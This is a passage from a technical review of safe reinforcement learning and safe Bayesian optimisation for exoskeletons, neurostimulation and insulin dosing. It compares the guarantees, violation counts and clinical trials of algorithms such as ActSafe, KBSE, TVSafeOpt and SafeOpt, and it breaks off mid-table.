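ActSafe starts from policies already known to be safe and learns a model of how actions change the state. Many models fit the data at any stage. ActSafe accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within the budget under the worst of them:

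max J_c(π, f) ≤ d, over all plausible models f

The algorithm first tries the accepted policies whose outcomes are least certain, much as StageOpt does with settings. The new data rule out some of the models, which allows the algorithm to accept more policies. It maximises the reward in a later stage.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a version of the algorithm that uses Gaussian processes keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. The theorem assumes a known cost function and a known upper limit on the norm of the true dynamics. This norm is the same quantity that users of SafeOpt cannot measure. The bound on the number of episodes the algorithm needs grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

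The practical version trains several neural networks on the same data. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. ActSafe measures this disagreement, σ, and plans as if each step cost

c(s, a) + κ·σ(s, a)

A large enough κ makes the estimate truly pessimistic. As and colleagues tune κ, the way programmers tune β in SafeOpt, so the theorem does not cover this version. The networks can also all be wrong together. If nobody in the training data had spasms, their predictions may agree and still be wrong for a wearer who has them.

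*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses the disagreement to train a safety filter. Its algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, trains the filter entirely inside the learned model and counts both falls and steps into uncertain regions as failures. The policy then works on the task with the filter in place, and the data it collects shrink the uncertain region, so the next filter can be less strict. In a check on a simulated cart and pole, the model's one-step predictions were accurate everywhere the filter classified as certain. That region was smaller than necessary, so the filter erred on the side of caution.

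### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning algorithms. In each task, a robot (a simple point robot, a car or a four-legged robot) has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Safety Gym records a safety violation when the robot enters a hazardous area or hits an obstacle.

Ji and colleagues rebuilt and extended Safety Gym as Safety-Gymnasium in 2023, partly because the software connecting the original to its physics engine was no longer being updated. They added tasks that reward legged robots for moving faster but count speeds above a set limit as unsafe. They also added robotic hands, teams of robots and more realistic camera images. Ji and colleagues compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments.

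The usual test of safety in these tasks is the expected total cost. Experiments by As and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25, the standard value from Safety Gym. If each unsafe step costs 1, a robot that spends 25 steps per episode in a hazard passes. For an exoskeleton that receives 50 commands a second, this would mean half a second over the limit in every 20 seconds. A wearer might accept a cuff pressing too hard for that long, but not a controller that lets them fall.

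### Violations during training and afterwards

Recent experiments differ in what the learner has before it starts and in which violations they count.

| Algorithm | Available before learning | Steps while learning | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, navigation by camera | 200,000 steps with no safety requirement | 5 million | Counted during training; far fewer than for the alternatives |
| KBSE | A definition of an unsafe state | 50,000 to 1 million | 24 to 105,113 during training |
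| Dyna-SAuR | 30,000 steps of data (cart-pole) or 4 million (walker) | Rounds of 40,000 | At most one per run on cart-pole during training |
| CAPSULE | 1 million steps of data | 1 million | Counted in separate test episodes |
| AutoSafe | A safe controller derived from the equations of motion | More than 20,000 on cart-pole | None on four tasks |

KBSE needs the least preparation, and it is the clearest example of how little can be learned from a safe final policy about the training that produced it. Majumdar and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robots. The ant, a four-legged robot, commits a violation when its body sinks to a height of 0.25 metres or below, and the humanoid commits one when it drops below a minimum height.

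| Robot | Training steps | Violations in training | Average cost in testing | Guaranteed chance of a safe episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | 7.8 | 64.3% |
| Mountain car | 50,000 | 342 | 18.2 | 57.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 200,000 | 24 | 0 | 97.2% |
| Hopper | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0 | 95.8% |
| Walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | 0 | 91.5% |
| Ant | 600,000 | 105,113 | 0 | 72.9% |
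| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0 | 87.2% |

The ant committed about one violation for every six training steps, then none in testing. Nine in ten of its violations came in the first 53% of training, so the policy became safer, but only after tens of thousands of violations. The guarantee is much weaker than the test result, since it permits an unsafe state in up to 27% of the ant's episodes. Majumdar and colleagues give no training counts for the Lagrangian methods they compared, so their experiments cannot show whether KBSE was safer than those methods during training.

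In its simplest tests, ActSafe used Gaussian processes and learned to control a pendulum and a cart-pole in ten episodes each without violating the safety limits. A version that relied on the average prediction broke the limits, but ActSafe's caution reduced its final reward. In the camera tasks, ActSafe had far lower safety costs than three other methods and slightly less reward than the best of them. As and colleagues first let the learner collect 200,000 steps with no safety requirement, because a neural network with random initial weights can't predict what is safe. A clinical system would also need those initial steps.

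Dyna-SAuR needs even more initial data. For the walker, a two-legged robot, Eisele and colleagues collected 4 million steps with a partly trained walking policy, adding random variation to its actions and replacing every second action with a purely random one. These steps had no safety constraints, and the failure count excludes any falls in them. Dyna-SAuR then had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the other methods. The comparison is fair because the other methods received the same number of unrestricted steps to warm up, but the initial data alone equal a hundred of Dyna-SAuR's rounds of online learning. The initial data can come from any existing record of the system in use. Such a record might exist for a widely used exoskeleton, but clinicians would have avoided most of the random movements that make the data informative.

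Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three running and hopping robots with speed limits. It broke the limits less often than the comparison methods, though a Lagrangian method earned more reward on two of the robots by breaking the limits more. All their results come from ten test episodes run after each policy update. These episodes measure how safe each updated policy was, but they leave out the exploratory actions between tests, which a wearer would have been exposed to during learning.

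### Comparing algorithms under identical conditions

A simulator can give every algorithm the same robot, limit and number of steps, and repeat the run with different random numbers. Researchers can also remove one component of an algorithm and repeat the runs. Eisele and colleagues did this with Dyna-SAuR and found that it could not learn a reliable filter without its compact description of the allowed actions. No clinical study could isolate a component so cleanly, because a person who has learned to walk with one controller is no longer a beginner when they try the next.

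The comparison by Cao and colleagues covers balancing a pole, controlling blood glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor and steering a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The table gives the average number of violations over five runs.

| Method | Cart-pole | Blood glucose | Quadrotor | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 74.4 | 24.4 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian | 99.2 | 23.6 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
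| Control barrier filter | 43.8 | 13.4 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Hard switch to a safe controller | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Lagrangian method had more violations than plain reinforcement learning on three of the four tasks. The barrier filter reduced violations on three tasks but increased them ninefold on the quadruped. A method's rank can therefore change with the robot, so a good result on a quadrotor is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a human leg.

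The two methods with the fewest violations both had a safe controller that could take over at any moment. Building such a controller requires a model of the system accurate enough to prove that the controller keeps the system within the limits. Cao and colleagues also had such a model for a physical cart-pole, and ran AutoSafe on the cart-pole three times at 50 commands a second. As the learner improved, it relied less and less on the safe controller. An exoskeleton is harder to model because its wearer pushes, stumbles and gets tired.

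### Simulated violations and real ones

The experiments do not test how an algorithm performs when its mistakes change the system it is learning to control. The simulated ant could learn as easily from its hundred-thousandth violation as from its first, but a wearer who falls may walk differently afterwards out of fear, or may refuse to continue.

Whether a person could undergo this much training depends on how long each step takes. For an exoskeleton receiving 50 commands a second, ActSafe's 5 million steps would take about 28 hours, which is feasible over several weeks, so the obstacle is the falls rather than the time. If each trial with a stimulator takes six seconds, as in the finger calibration, 5 million trials would take almost a year of uninterrupted stimulation. Even KBSE's shortest training, at 50,000 steps, would take 83 hours and require almost ninety times as many trials as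 the patient in the StageOpt study had.

The simulator also gives the exact cost, because it computes a robot's speed or body height without error. The experimenter supplies the threshold, so none of the five algorithms has to learn the limit. The results therefore do not extend to a wearer whose tolerance is unknown.

One of Majumdar and colleagues' experiments suggests how much the choice of safety limit matters. They trained the hopper, a one-legged robot, with three different minimum heights. It committed 3,745 violations in training with a limit of 0.80 metres, 2,155 with 0.75, and none with 0.70. If a body's true limit were 0.80 and the designers had assumed 0.70, the log could contain no violations even though the robot repeatedly dropped too low.

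### Finishing the training before anyone wears the device

Much of this criticism does not apply if training takes place entirely in simulation and the wearer uses only the finished policy. The violations and the millions of steps then do not matter, because nobody is attached to the robot during training. Some exoskeleton developers already train controllers this way.

The safety of a policy trained in simulation depends on how well it copes with differences between the simulator and the person. To imitate such differences, As and colleagues trained ActSafe for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment, then changed the robot's motor gearing and the damping of the floor. The full algorithm adapted safely. Without its pessimism, and without an optimiser that keeps each update away from the cost limit, it sometimes broke the limit after the change. Pessimism also reduced the reward in some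 cases. The safe adaptation is encouraging, but the experimenters chose both changes, and the second environment was still a simulation with an exact cost. A new wearer may differ from the model in ways that nobody thought to vary, including how much force hurts.

Because a policy that is fixed after training cannot adapt to its wearer, it has to be cautious enough for the most sensitive potential user, which will make it weaker than necessary for most others. A compromise is to train the large network in simulation and then adjust only two or three settings on the wearer, such as the strength and timing of assistance. The search is then small enough for SafeOpt or LoSBO, though someone still has to find a safe seed and a valid slope limit for that person.

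## Computer experiments with simulated patients

Noisy answers, many settings and changes over time make a patient harder to learn on than a simulated robot. Researchers can set the strength of each difficulty in a simulated patient and measure its effect.

### Small effects in noisy measurements

Researchers often describe the strength of a treatment by its effect size, Cohen's d, which is the average change the treatment causes divided by the standard deviation of the measurement. In one study of deep brain stimulation, which sends current through electrodes implanted in the brain, stimulation shortened reaction times with d = 0.185. The change was highly statistically significant but much smaller than the ordinary variation from one response to the next. At d = 0.1, a single setting needs 400 trials for the average effect to reach twice its standard error.

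Dastin-van Rijn and Widge collected 42 studies of stimulation and drugs for *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*. Effect sizes ranged from 0.087 to 2.016, with an average of 0.42, and about a third were below 0.2. Typical effects are probably smaller, because the review included only statistically significant results and kept the largest when an article reported several measurements of one outcome.

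They then simulated patients whose stimulation had two adjustable settings, the current (0 to 500 µA) and the width of each pulse (0 to 200 µs). Each patient had a hidden surface that gave the benefit of every combination. There were 20 surfaces for each effect size from 0.1 to 0.6, and every reading included noise with a standard deviation of 1. A curved safety line excluded combinations where both settings were high, because tolerance depends on the total charge per pulse. The benefit fell to zero along this line and wherever the current or pulse width was zero. The program had eight sessions of 150 trials, and its score was the true benefit of the setting it recommended, as a share of the best possible benefit.

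Five rules for choosing the next test all scored above 80% when the effect size was greater than 0.3. At an effect size of 0.2, the best rule scored 70%. At 0.1, the best scored 22%, and three of the five did no better than random choice.

The programs had spent too many trials at the edges of the range. The Gaussian process stays less certain about a setting at the edge than one in the middle, because no settings beyond the edge are tested. When the effect is weak, the predictions are nearly flat, so the uncertainty largely determines where the programs test next. Collecting more data or adding a third parameter made the imbalance worse. Most of these trials would give a patient either no useful dose or one at the limit of what is safe.

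As a remedy, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge first replaced the ordinary kernel, which depends only on the distance between two settings, with an iterated Brownian bridge kernel, which also depends on position and falls to zero at the edges. The model then treats the value at an edge as known, so the program gains nothing by testing there. But the safety line runs through the inside of the range, where this kernel has no such effect. They therefore added an input warp, which shifts settings outwards in the model, especially those near the safety line, so that the line coincides with the outer edge. At an effect size of 0.1, the best score rose from 22% to 70%. Early in the search, the best score across all effect sizes rose from 7% to 65%.

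Some of this improvement comes from the kernel's assumption that the benefit is zero at the edges, which happened to be true along most of the edges of the simulated surfaces. If a patient's best setting is at the highest available current, this kernel can't find it.

The program was also given the true safety limit throughout, so the study measures how noise affects the search for benefit but not how it affects safety. The kernel's warp is built from this limit, so it could not be built if the limit were unknown. SafeOpt also expands its safe set by testing near the edge of the region it has certified as safe, which is where this kernel discourages testing. A program could use an ordinary kernel for safety and the boundary-avoiding kernel only for benefit, since StageOpt already models the two separately, but the simulations did not include that combination.

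### Thousands of settings at once

HdSafeBO, the algorithm in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, is for problems with hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers. It makes the search manageable in three ways.

First, it compresses each setting into a shorter list of numbers while preserving the distances between settings. Most kernels depend only on distance, so if the compression preserves distances exactly, the Gaussian process makes the same predictions in both spaces, and a safety guarantee carries over. Real compressions preserve distances only approximately. For a spinal electrode array, Wei and colleagues turned each stimulation setting into a 52 × 14 pixel image of the electric field, then trained a neural network to reduce the image to 16 numbers. Distances before and after compression had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.89 for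 a standard network of the same type.

Second, the algorithm searches only within a box around the best safe setting found so far. The box doubles in width after a run of trials that are safe and better than before, and halves after a run of trials that are unsafe or bring no improvement.

Third, its safety test can be lenient. Let g(x) be the safety margin, with predicted value μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The program may try x if

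μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ 0

If the Gaussian process is correct, the true margin exceeds μ + βσ with probability 1 − Φ(β), where Φ(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below β. Any setting that passes the test is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − Φ(β). To guarantee a probability of α, the user needs Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α, which limits how large β can be:

| Required probability that a trial is safe (α) | Largest permitted β | Bound used |
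|---|---|---|
| 99% | −2.33 | Lower |
| 95% | −1.64 | Lower |
| 50% | 0 | The prediction itself |
| 30% | 0.52 | Upper |
| 2.3% | 2 | Upper |

Requiring a safety probability above 50% makes β negative, and the test then uses a lower confidence bound, as SafeOpt does. Wei and colleagues set β = 2 in all their experiments. By the formula, this guarantees only that each trial has at least a 2.3% chance of being safe. The program may then try a setting with a predicted margin of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, although its chance of being safe is only 16% under the model. Wei and colleagues argue that in many applications, prior knowledge has already narrowed the search to a range where a good share of settings are safe. The share of trials that turn out to be safe then depends mostly on that range.

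The first simulation used random functions with 1,000 inputs and gave each algorithm 500 trials, including 200 starting points. A setting counted as safe if its value was above −0.75. Averaged over 100 runs, 81% of HdSafeBO's choices were safe, compared with 77% to 78% for five other algorithms, and HdSafeBO found clearly better settings. SafeOpt could not expand from its starting points. If the values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a random choice is safe 77% of the time, so the five other algorithms were no safer than chance and HdSafeBO was about four percentage points safer. In a clinic, a rate of 81% would mean that about one trial in five was unsafe.

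In the second simulation, a model hand with 55 muscles had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. The policy used a table of 55 × 65 = 3,575 weights to compute muscle activations from 65 observations. The algorithm treated the whole table as one setting and each attempt as one trial, so this was still Bayesian optimisation even though the policy responded to the state of the hand. Compression reduced the 55 muscles to 5 groups that work together, leaving 325 weights. None of the competing algorithms could improve the grip when they searched all 3,575 weights. When they searched the compressed space instead, they still learned more slowly than HdSafeBO and made more unsafe choices.

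The compression depended on 1,000 recorded attempts by a different controller that had already trained for 150,000 steps. "Unsafe" meant only that a dropped bottle landed too fast, regardless of strain on the muscles or joints. Some of the competing methods learned to drop the bottle gently, which counted as safe.

Wei and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm in turn. Without the box, the search was less safe and less successful, and without the safety test it made more unsafe choices early on. Raising β from 0 to 16 made the test far more lenient but changed the results only slightly, so the box probably provided much of the protection.

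In the third simulation, a computer model of the spinal cord calculated which leg muscles each stimulation setting would activate. A setting was unsafe if it activated any muscle group above 95%. Nearly half of the 218,000 settings were safe. HdSafeBO had the highest share of safe choices and controlled the two target muscles more selectively than the other algorithms. The group then used it on a patient, again within a range narrowed by clinical experience.

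### Patients who change over time

To follow a best setting that moves with disease, medication or the time of day, Fleming and colleagues multiply the usual kernel by a second one that depends on when each reading took place:

k = kₛ(x, x′) · (1 − ε)^(|t − t′|/2)

Here t and t′ are the trial numbers of two readings, and the forgetting factor ε sets how quickly old readings lose influence. If ε is 0, every reading counts forever. If ε is 0.22, a reading from six trials ago has a weight of 0.78³ = 0.47. For daily rhythms they use a factor that repeats with period T:

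exp(−2 sin²(π|t − t′|/T)/ℓ²)

Readings from the same time of day count fully, and readings from 12 hours away count least. The length scale ℓ sets the size of this difference.

The simulated patient was a set of 50 linked oscillators running at about 8 cycles a second, a standard model of the brain activity behind tremor. When the oscillators move in step, the tremor is severe, and a pulse at the right moment in the cycle pushes them out of step. Across 3,000 trials representing 30 days, Fleming and colleagues moved this best moment gradually, in a daily cycle, or both. In all three cases, the time-varying program stayed closer to the best moment than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did.

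The program's performance depended on its assumptions about time. With both kinds of drift present, a program that relied only on forgetting did poorly when ε was below 0.04, because old readings kept too much influence. The best value of ε was 0.22, and above that the program forgot too quickly to locate the best moment. A program that relied only on a daily cycle failed when the true period differed from the assumed one, but adding forgetting largely corrected this. The simulations covered only slow drift, not sudden changes such as a patient standing up and starting to walk.

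They also had no safety constraint. A forgetting rate that works well for tracking the best setting may leave the program with almost no safe settings. In the earlier Gaussian process example, a single reading of 2 at 1.0 mA gave a lower bound of 0.7, so the current qualified as safe. If the program uses the forgetting kernel with ε = 0.22 and tests other currents, the lower bound at 1.0 mA falls below zero after two trials. With ε = 0.02, this takes 19 trials. The program would have to keep retesting currents it had already approved. SafeOpt has the opposite problem, since it never withdraws an approved setting.

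Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, combine a time-dependent kernel with an explicit limit on drift. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, requires a number L(t), the most that any safety margin can change between one trial and the next. Before each trial it widens all the old confidence bounds by this amount, and it then approves a setting x′ only if some setting x in the previous safe set satisfies

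lₜ(x) − L·|x − x′| − L(t) ≥ 0

Suppose the lower bound on the margin at 1.0 mA is 4 points, the margin changes by at most 5 points per mA, and drift changes the margin by at most 0.5 points per trial. The safe set then extends (4 − 0.5)/5 = 0.7 mA beyond 1.0 mA, compared with 0.8 mA without drift. If no new readings tighten the bound, the bound falls by 0.5 points per trial, and after eight trials 1.0 mA no longer qualifies as safe based on its own bound. If the safe set becomes empty, the algorithm stops.

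If the limits on slope, norm and drift are all correct, every setting in the safe set is safe at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee of finding a good setting applies only while the patient is not changing.

In a simulation with a moving safe region, the starting point became unsafe. TVSafeOpt removed it from the safe set, while SafeOpt kept it. A second test simulated a gas compressor station with real data on demand and wear. TVSafeOpt's safe sets had 74% fewer violations than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the region that was actually safe, and its regret was 75% higher, which in treatment would mean weaker therapy.

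Li and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on slope and drift are hard to obtain, and offer a version without them that checks only the lower confidence bound. On a patient, the drift limit L(t) may be harder to set than the slope limit. In the finger-calibration study, the currents participants needed shifted by 2 to 4 mA between sessions. If a pain limit shifted by 2 mA overnight, then at a slope of 5 points per mA the margin would change by 10 points, the full length of the pain scale. An L(t) large enough to allow for that change would empty the safe set, so every session would have to start from a new safe seed.

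Both methods treat drift as dependent on time, not on what the program does. That is reasonable for disease and daily rhythms, but muscle fatigue depends on the current the program has already delivered, so it still requires a model with states.

### Diabetes: a known limit and an unknown dose

Simulated patients are especially well developed in diabetes research. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin and have to take it with meals to keep their blood glucose down. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can push it dangerously low within hours. The lower limit is 70 mg/dl for everyone, but the dose that would push glucose below it varies from person to person. The UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts, models how glucose responds to insulin in virtual patients with different bodies.

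Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, define the safety margin as the lowest glucose reading after the meal's peak, minus 70. They start from a dose known to be safe, such as no mealtime insulin. The program then chooses each dose x to minimise

A(x) − τ·ln(l(x))

where A(x) scores the dose by its expected cost and how much there is to learn from it, l(x) is the lower confidence bound on the safety margin, and τ is a small positive number. The second term is a barrier. As the lower bound approaches zero, −ln(l) rises without limit, so the program stays inside the region it believes to be safe. This replaces SafeOpt's slope limit, but the proof still requires a bound on the norm. The constraint also ignores high glucose, so a dose of zero passes as safe even though it leaves the meal untreated.

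In *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Krishnamoorthy and Doyle ran the method on ten virtual adults who ate three meals a day of varying size for three weeks. Over those 630 meals, glucose fell slightly below 70 mg/dl five times and never reached the severe level of 54. Three of the low readings occurred in one patient and two in another. The program used the same settings for all ten patients and had no earlier data about any of them. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle also tested it successfully on 50 virtual patients from a different simulator, so its success is less likely to depend on a quirk of the first.

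Policies that finish training before they are used on the patient do worse. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) trained policies with eight algorithms for CMDPs, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods. Each policy learned on a single virtual patient from one age group and type of diabetes and was then tested on nine others. The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dl.

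Seven of the eight algorithms met the target of keeping their training patient's glucose in range more than 80% of the time. All seven missed it on new patients, where time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower. CPO, for example, fell from 87% to 77%. A separate risk score that gives extra weight to low glucose also got worse for all seven. The eighth algorithm stayed below 40% time in range on both the training patient and the new patients. Training on one patient is a severe test, and a policy trained on many virtual patients might lose less. But the result shows that a policy can meet its safety target in training and miss it on a new patient from the same simulator.

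Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter that predicts glucose over the next two hours for each of the policy's preferred doses. Its predictor combines several learned patterns of glucose change and weights them using the patient's recent readings, so it adapts to the patient without trying experimental doses. The filter penalises any dose predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dl, which leaves a 10 mg/dl margin for prediction errors. If the predictor overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dl with probability 1 − α, a dose that passes the filter keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dl over those two hours with at least that probability.

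The filter makes risky doses less likely but does not block them. It also suspends its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dl, because it reacted too strongly to small errors in that range. The theorem does not cover either case.

Adding the filter to CPO raised time in range by 14 percentage points for virtual patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump. Gains for type 1 diabetes were smaller, averaging 6 points. In patients without a pump, three of the algorithms kept glucose in range slightly longer but made it swing more widely. A simpler filter with fixed rules often did harm. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised it again.

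### What a simulated patient leaves out

In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), every virtual patient ate the same four meals at the same times each day for 44 days. Fixed meals make comparisons between controllers fair, but real patients skip lunch or forget to report a snack. Kwon and colleagues' simulator is more realistic in one respect, because its patients do not always follow the program's advice. But the researchers warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make their filter's predictions wrong.

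*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers for a simulated full body with 416 muscles on 22 tasks, such as walking, squatting and climbing stairs. It compared the simulated muscle activity with recordings from people and found that a controller could get better at a task without using its muscles more realistically. It also cites a comparison of two controllers that copied human movement about equally well, in which the one trained only on the movement had much larger errors in ground forces and joint loads. An exoskeleton policy could therefore look safe in simulation because the joint angles are right, even though the simulated load on the wearer's knee is wrong.

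None of these models simulates pain. The hand model measures the speed of a falling bottle, the spinal model measures muscle activation, and the tremor model has no safety limit. A programmer could add a formula that converts current into discomfort, but would have to choose the current at which a patient would want to stop. That current varied more than threefold among the people Flodin and colleagues stimulated.

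## Trials of brain and spinal cord stimulation

Programmers do not choose the safety limits of a living subject, so an experiment on animals or patients can test whether an algorithm finds them. Researchers have run a few such experiments with electrodes in the brain or over the spinal cord, all using Bayesian optimisation rather than full reinforcement learning. The definition of an unsafe event varies widely between experiments, from poor memory in a rat to a large leg movement in a patient.

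### A memory limit in rats

Stimulating the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, may suppress epileptic seizures, but it can also impair memory. *Characterizing the memory deficits from asynchronous distributed hippocampal stimulation* (Ghetiya, 2019) measured this harm in rats. Each rat explored a box with three objects for three and a half minutes and returned later, after one object had been moved. Rats prefer novelty, so a rat that remembers the layout spends more time at the moved object. Stimulation at both 2 V and 4 V significantly impaired memory compared with sham stimulation.

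Ghetiya then used ordinary Bayesian optimisation to search for the voltages that gave each rat its best and worst memory. The curves differed considerably from rat to rat. Searching for the worst setting in an animal helps to show where the limit lies, but nobody could do this deliberately in a patient.

Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024) developed *SAFE-OPT*, an algorithm that learns this kind of limit for each animal. They configured it in a simulation built with data from an initial group of rats, then ran it on new rats and compared it with Bayesian optimisation that had no safety constraint. SAFE-OPT found a high amplitude that left memory intact and never chose one above the rat's own limit. It needed about as many tests as the unconstrained method.

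Cole and colleagues tuned their algorithm by trial and error in a simulation. This partly answers Fiedler and colleagues' objection that nobody can tune a safe algorithm that way on the subject it is meant to protect. However, the chosen configuration protects a new rat only if that rat's memory worsens with stimulation amplitude in roughly the same way as in the earlier rats.

The problem was also easier than most clinical ones, because the algorithm searched over amplitude alone. It looked for the highest amplitude that did no harm, which is the best treatment only if higher amplitudes also suppress more seizures. Unlike the human trials, though, the experiment compared the algorithm with an optimiser that was free to cross the safety limit.

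### A fixed range in place of a learned limit

A year later, *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues, 2025) tested an optimiser on rats. The rats had to switch between two rules, which rewarded them for going either to a lit port or to a particular side. After every trial, the optimiser chose a new current to make their responses faster. It did not learn a safety limit, so its only protection against too much current was a fixed range of 0 to 350 µA.

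Each of the six rats completed 775 trials over five days. For every rat, the program found a current that shortened reaction time by about 50 milliseconds, about as much as the laboratory's standard 300 µA did. Personalising the current therefore brought no clear advantage. However, the researchers had needed months of manual tests on many rats to find the standard current, while the program needed five days per rat.

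The program used the boundary-avoiding kernel from *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*. Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues added an expected-benefit curve that does not have to fall to zero at the highest current, so the program could also find a best setting there. This mattered because several rats responded fastest near the highest current.

In separate sessions, the researchers tested currents spread evenly over the range. In most rats, the current that gave the fastest responses also made them slightly less accurate and slower to start a trial. The loss of accuracy was too small to be significant when the rats later received their personal settings. Still, an optimiser that uses only reaction time does not account for such a loss. StageOpt could treat accuracy as a safety function with its own threshold, but only if the researchers thought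 to measure it.

The experiment also tested an assumption behind all these methods, that the response to one setting does not depend on the setting before it. This held for reaction time in rats, so the program could treat each trial separately. Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues note that comparable experiments in people have found effects that carry over from one trial to the next. In a person, the program would have to keep each setting for several trials, which would prolong both the search and the exposure to any bad setting.

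### Finding the limit in patients with tremor

*Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues, 2022) tested automatic tuning on fifteen people, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor, a disorder that makes the hands shake during movement. All had had an implanted brain stimulator for at least two and a half years, and clinicians had already found a good setting for each person. The program kept the pulse width and frequency from that setting and chose only the voltage and which of the electrode's four contacts to use.

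In the first phase, a neurologist set the highest permitted voltage on each contact for ten patients. In the second phase, the program had to find the limits itself for seven patients, two of whom had also taken part in the first. The only fixed limit was 5 V.

The program waited ten seconds after each change of setting. The patient then did two ten-second tasks, such as holding both arms out, while a smartwatch scored the tremor from 0 to 4. The patient also rated side effects as 0 (none), 1 (transient or mild), 2 (moderate) or 3 (severe). Typical side effects were tingling and muscle contractions in the face, arm or leg.

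To compare settings, the program added a penalty to the change in tremor score of 1 for a mild side effect, 4 for a moderate one and 5 for a severe one. A moderate side effect therefore cancelled even the largest possible improvement in tremor.

The second phase used a version of SafeOpt with a safe seed of 1 V on each of the four contacts. For each contact, a separate Gaussian process predicted the side-effect rating at higher voltages, and the program approved a voltage if the upper confidence bound on the rating was below 3. Only a severe side effect therefore counted as a violation, and the program could approve a voltage predicted to cause a moderate one.

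This version had no Lipschitz constant. Sarikhani and colleagues acknowledge that leaving it out makes the safe set grow more aggressively, so they capped each increase by hand. The caps depended on the worst side effect the patient had reported so far with the same contact or combination of contacts.

| Worst side effect so far | Largest increase with one contact | Largest increase with a combination of contacts |
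|---|---|---|
| None | 1 V | 1.5 V |
| Mild | 0.5 V | 0 V |
| Moderate or severe | 0 V | 0 V |

Whenever the algorithm and the cap disagreed, the program used the smaller increase.

### How much the caps contributed

Suppose a patient feels nothing at 1 V and 2 V and reports a mild side effect at 3 V. Sarikhani and colleagues assumed that side effects get worse as voltage rises, so they fitted a quadratic curve to the ratings as the model's starting prediction. For these three ratings the curve is

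predicted rating = 0.5·(x − 1)·(x − 2)

where x is the voltage. It gives 1.9 at 3.5 V and 3 at 4 V. Once the program adds its uncertainty, it will stop somewhere below 4 V. The cap stops it at 3.5 V. In this case the two safeguards nearly agree, and either would probably have been enough.

Now suppose the patient feels nothing at 3 V either. The curve is then flat at zero, so only the model's uncertainty can stop the program from trying a higher voltage. The cap allows 4 V, so it would not prevent a severe side effect that begins at 3.8 V without a milder warning, and the model may not prevent it either. Both safeguards depend on the patient feeling something mild before something severe. That is a reasonable assumption for tingling and muscle contractions, but a seizure may come without warning.

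The caps alone would have made a workable procedure. If stimulation started at 1 V, a patient with no side effects would reach the 5 V ceiling in four increases, and a moderate side effect would end the increases on that contact. Clinicians already do something similar by hand. In *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, the team started at 0.5 mA and raised the current by 0.5 mA at a time, up to 1.5 mA for electrodes deep in the brain and 3.5 mA for those on its surface. A neurologist watched the brain recording for afterdischarges, bursts of abnormal activity that continue after the stimulation stops. Watching the recording protects against seizures better than a side-effect rating does, because the recording can reveal a danger that the patient doesn't feel.

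Sarikhani and colleagues do not report how often the cap was smaller than the algorithm's own proposal, and they did not test the caps without the algorithm. The trial therefore shows that the combination is workable, but not that the Gaussian process made anyone safer. The software calculated both limits at every step, so the researchers could partly answer whether it did by counting how often each limit applied, without treating another patient. The 5 V ceiling, the familiar pulse settings and an emergency switch that could quickly turn off the stimulation gave further protection that did not come from learning.

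### Side effects, tests and benefit

Sarikhani and colleagues also omit the trial's main safety result, the number of mild, moderate and severe side effects in each phase. They call the system safe and say it effectively avoided settings that cause side effects.

The program's rules imply a rough minimum for the number of patients who had side effects. The program began by passing current between a single contact and the case of the stimulator. If this relieved the tremor only with side effects, or failed to relieve it and caused side effects below 4 V, the program switched to passing current between contacts. Four of the ten patients in the first phase and five of the seven in the second ended up with a setting of this kind, so at least that many must have had a side effect of some grade.

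The share may be higher in the second phase because the program has to cause side effects to find where they begin, but with so few patients, the difference could also be chance. These rules don't distinguish a mild tingle from a severe contraction, so we can't tell from the minimum whether anyone crossed the formal limit.

The table combines the published results for individual patients. The tremor score comes from a clinical examination. Its maximum is 28 to 32 points, depending on the patient, and lower scores are better.

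| | Neurologist set the limits | Program found the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 7 |
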